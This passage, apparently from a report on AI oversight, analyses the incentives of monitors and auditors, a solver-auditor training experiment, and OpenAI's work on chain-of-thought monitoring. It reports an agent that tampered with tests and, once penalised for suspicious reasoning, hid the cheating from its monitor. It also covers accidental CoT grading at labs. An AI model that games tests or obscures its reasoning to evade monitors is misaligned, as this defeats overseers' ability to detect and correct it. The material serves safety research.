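The discussion so far has assumed that the share of dangerous transcripts stays fixed during training, but it changes if the developer also trains the agent that the monitor watches. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse this as a game between a solver, which answers a question, and an auditor, which decides whether to send the answer for a more resource-intensive check.

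The auditor earns *r*<sub>catch</sub> for catching a bad answer, loses *r*<sub>fp</sub> for challenging a good one, and pays *r*<sub>audit</sub> for every audit. If the solver gives a good answer with probability *p*, the average gain from an audit is

$$(1-p)\,r_{\text{catch}}-p\,r_{\text{fp}}-r_{\text{audit}} = r_{\text{catch}}-r_{\text{audit}}-p\,(r_{\text{catch}}+r_{\text{fp}})$$

Agarwal and colleagues call this the audit margin. It falls steadily as the solver improves. The next table uses a reward of 10 for a catch and a penalty of 1 for each false alarm and each audit.

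| Share of good answers | Audit margin |
|---|---|
| 50% | +3.5 |
| 80% | +0.2 |
| 90% | −0.9 |
| 99.9% | −2.0 |

Once more than about 82% of answers are good, the auditor learns to stop auditing. The solver loses reward when an audit exposes a bad answer, but under the model's assumptions it also benefits from bad answers, for instance because a persuasive wrong answer wins approval elsewhere in its training. The solver is better off behaving well only if the chance of an audit, multiplied by the reward lost when caught, exceeds that benefit. When audits become rare, bad answers return, and auditing becomes worthwhile again.

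Under these conditions, the game has one balance point, at which the solver gives good answers 82% of the time. Only the auditor's rewards determine that figure. If the developer doubles the reward that the solver loses when caught, the auditor audits half as often at the balance point, and the solver gives just as many bad answers. The balance point also isn't generally stable, so training may keep circling around it.

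When 99.9% of answers are good, blind audits are worthwhile only if the reward for a catch is at least about 2,000 times the cost of an audit. A monitor with evidence needs a much smaller reward. If it challenges only the transcripts that the informative monitor flags, 8.3% of which are dangerous, about 23 times the cost of an audit is enough. But the incentive to collect that evidence also shrinks as the agent improves. Under the log score, a monitor can gain at most 0.33 points per transcript over reporting the base rate when 10% of transcripts are dangerous, and at most 0.008 points when 0.1% are. Planting known dangerous cases in the monitor's training would keep its incentive from disappearing, whatever the agent does.

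### Rewards that change during training

Agarwal and colleagues propose changing the rewards as the solver and auditor learn. They tested this with two copies of a coding version of Qwen2.5-7B, one for each role. The solver either wrote a program for a given problem or declined to answer. If it wrote one, the auditor could either write a single test meant to expose a bug or let the program pass. A separate set of tests checked whether the program was correct.

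The experimenters gave each outcome a value: 1 for a correct program that the auditor let through, 0.5 for a bug it caught, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a missed bug. The training rewards were separate from these values. An automatic controller chose the rewards from eight preset tables, trained the solver and then the auditor with GRPO, and measured the total value on problems held out from training. Over 80 rounds, it increasingly chose the tables that had recently produced the best results, but still occasionally tried others.

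Agarwal and colleagues compared this with three baselines. The first trained both models with a fixed reward for correctness, the second used a fixed version of the more detailed reward table, and the third trained only the solver. They defined a hallucination as an incorrect program that the solver submitted instead of declining.

| Training method | Hallucinations on held-out problems after training |
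|---|---|
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed detailed rewards | 59.8% |
| Fixed correctness reward | 60.8% |
| Solver only | 62.2% |

The rate started at 61.9%, so the baselines barely changed it. Changing rewards produced a rate 52% lower than the best baseline. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate coding benchmark, the rate was 56.8%, 32% lower than the 84.0% for the fixed correctness reward.

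A solver that declined every problem would have no hallucinations, and part of the improvement on LiveCodeBench came from declining more often. The solver trained with changing rewards solved fewer problems overall than the one trained with the fixed correctness reward. By the experimenters' own values, its results on LiveCodeBench were also worse than those of the untrained model. But it became more selective, since the programs it submitted were correct more often than those of any other version.

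The experiment shows that changing rewards can move a pair of models out of a poor pattern of behaviour, but each method had only one training run. It also provides little evidence about rare danger. More than half of the solver's initial answers were wrong, so the auditor had plenty to catch, and the hallucination rate measures the solver's mistakes whether or not the auditor noticed them. A developer who tries this method with GRPO should probably remove the division, which would cancel many of the changes in the size of the rewards.

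### Agents that learn to look safe

In the coding experiment, tests exposed a faulty program even when the auditor missed it. Developers rarely have such tests for sabotage or deception, so they may be tempted to penalise an agent whenever a monitor raises an alarm. The agent can then increase its reward either by behaving better or by becoming harder to catch.

You can't tell from the number of alarms which of these has happened. In the running example, the number would fall from 1,089 to 999 whether training stopped the agent from doing the 90 dangerous things that the informative monitor had caught or taught it to do all 90 without being noticed.

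OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment in which an agent had to make a program pass a set of tests and could cheat by tampering with them. OpenAI penalised the agent when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The agent solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than one trained without the penalty, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. The unpenalised agent wrote in its reasoning that it would skip the tests, while the penalised agent wrote about possible causes of a bug and then replaced a test with a line that did nothing.

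The experiment showed the monitor only the agent's reasoning, to isolate the effect of penalising it. A monitor that also read the code might have caught that change, but the change would be harder to spot in thousands of lines of new code. In OpenAI's tests, a monitor that read both reasoning and actions was far more effective than one that read only actions. A developer who penalises suspicious reasoning may therefore lose their best source of evidence.

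OpenAI recommended against applying strong training pressure to an agent's reasoning. It found that light pressure could improve behaviour, but warned that developers would struggle to tell when an agent had begun to hide its intentions. If the raw reasoning is unsuitable for customers, a separate model can summarise it, so the developer doesn't have to train the agent to make its reasoning presentable.

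OpenAI still aims to keep its monitors' evidence out of the reward in this way, and its October 2026 description of its monitoring system discusses avoiding incentives for obfuscation and evasion as a separate topic. In May 2026, however, it disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it said it was improving its processes to prevent further accidents. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI shared an early draft of its findings and changed it in response to the reviewers' most important criticisms.

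Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' written reasoning more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The review notes that Anthropic's case that its models are safe relies little on this reasoning, so the accidents weakened that case less than they would have at a company whose case depended on it.

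Training may make a model's written reasoning less useful as evidence even when the monitor's score is not part of the reward. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models can both increase a model's ability to control what its written reasoning shows. Improvements in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, also help it solve problems without writing down its reasoning. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how well a monitor will work, but OpenAI expects written reasoning to become less reliable evidence as models become more capable.
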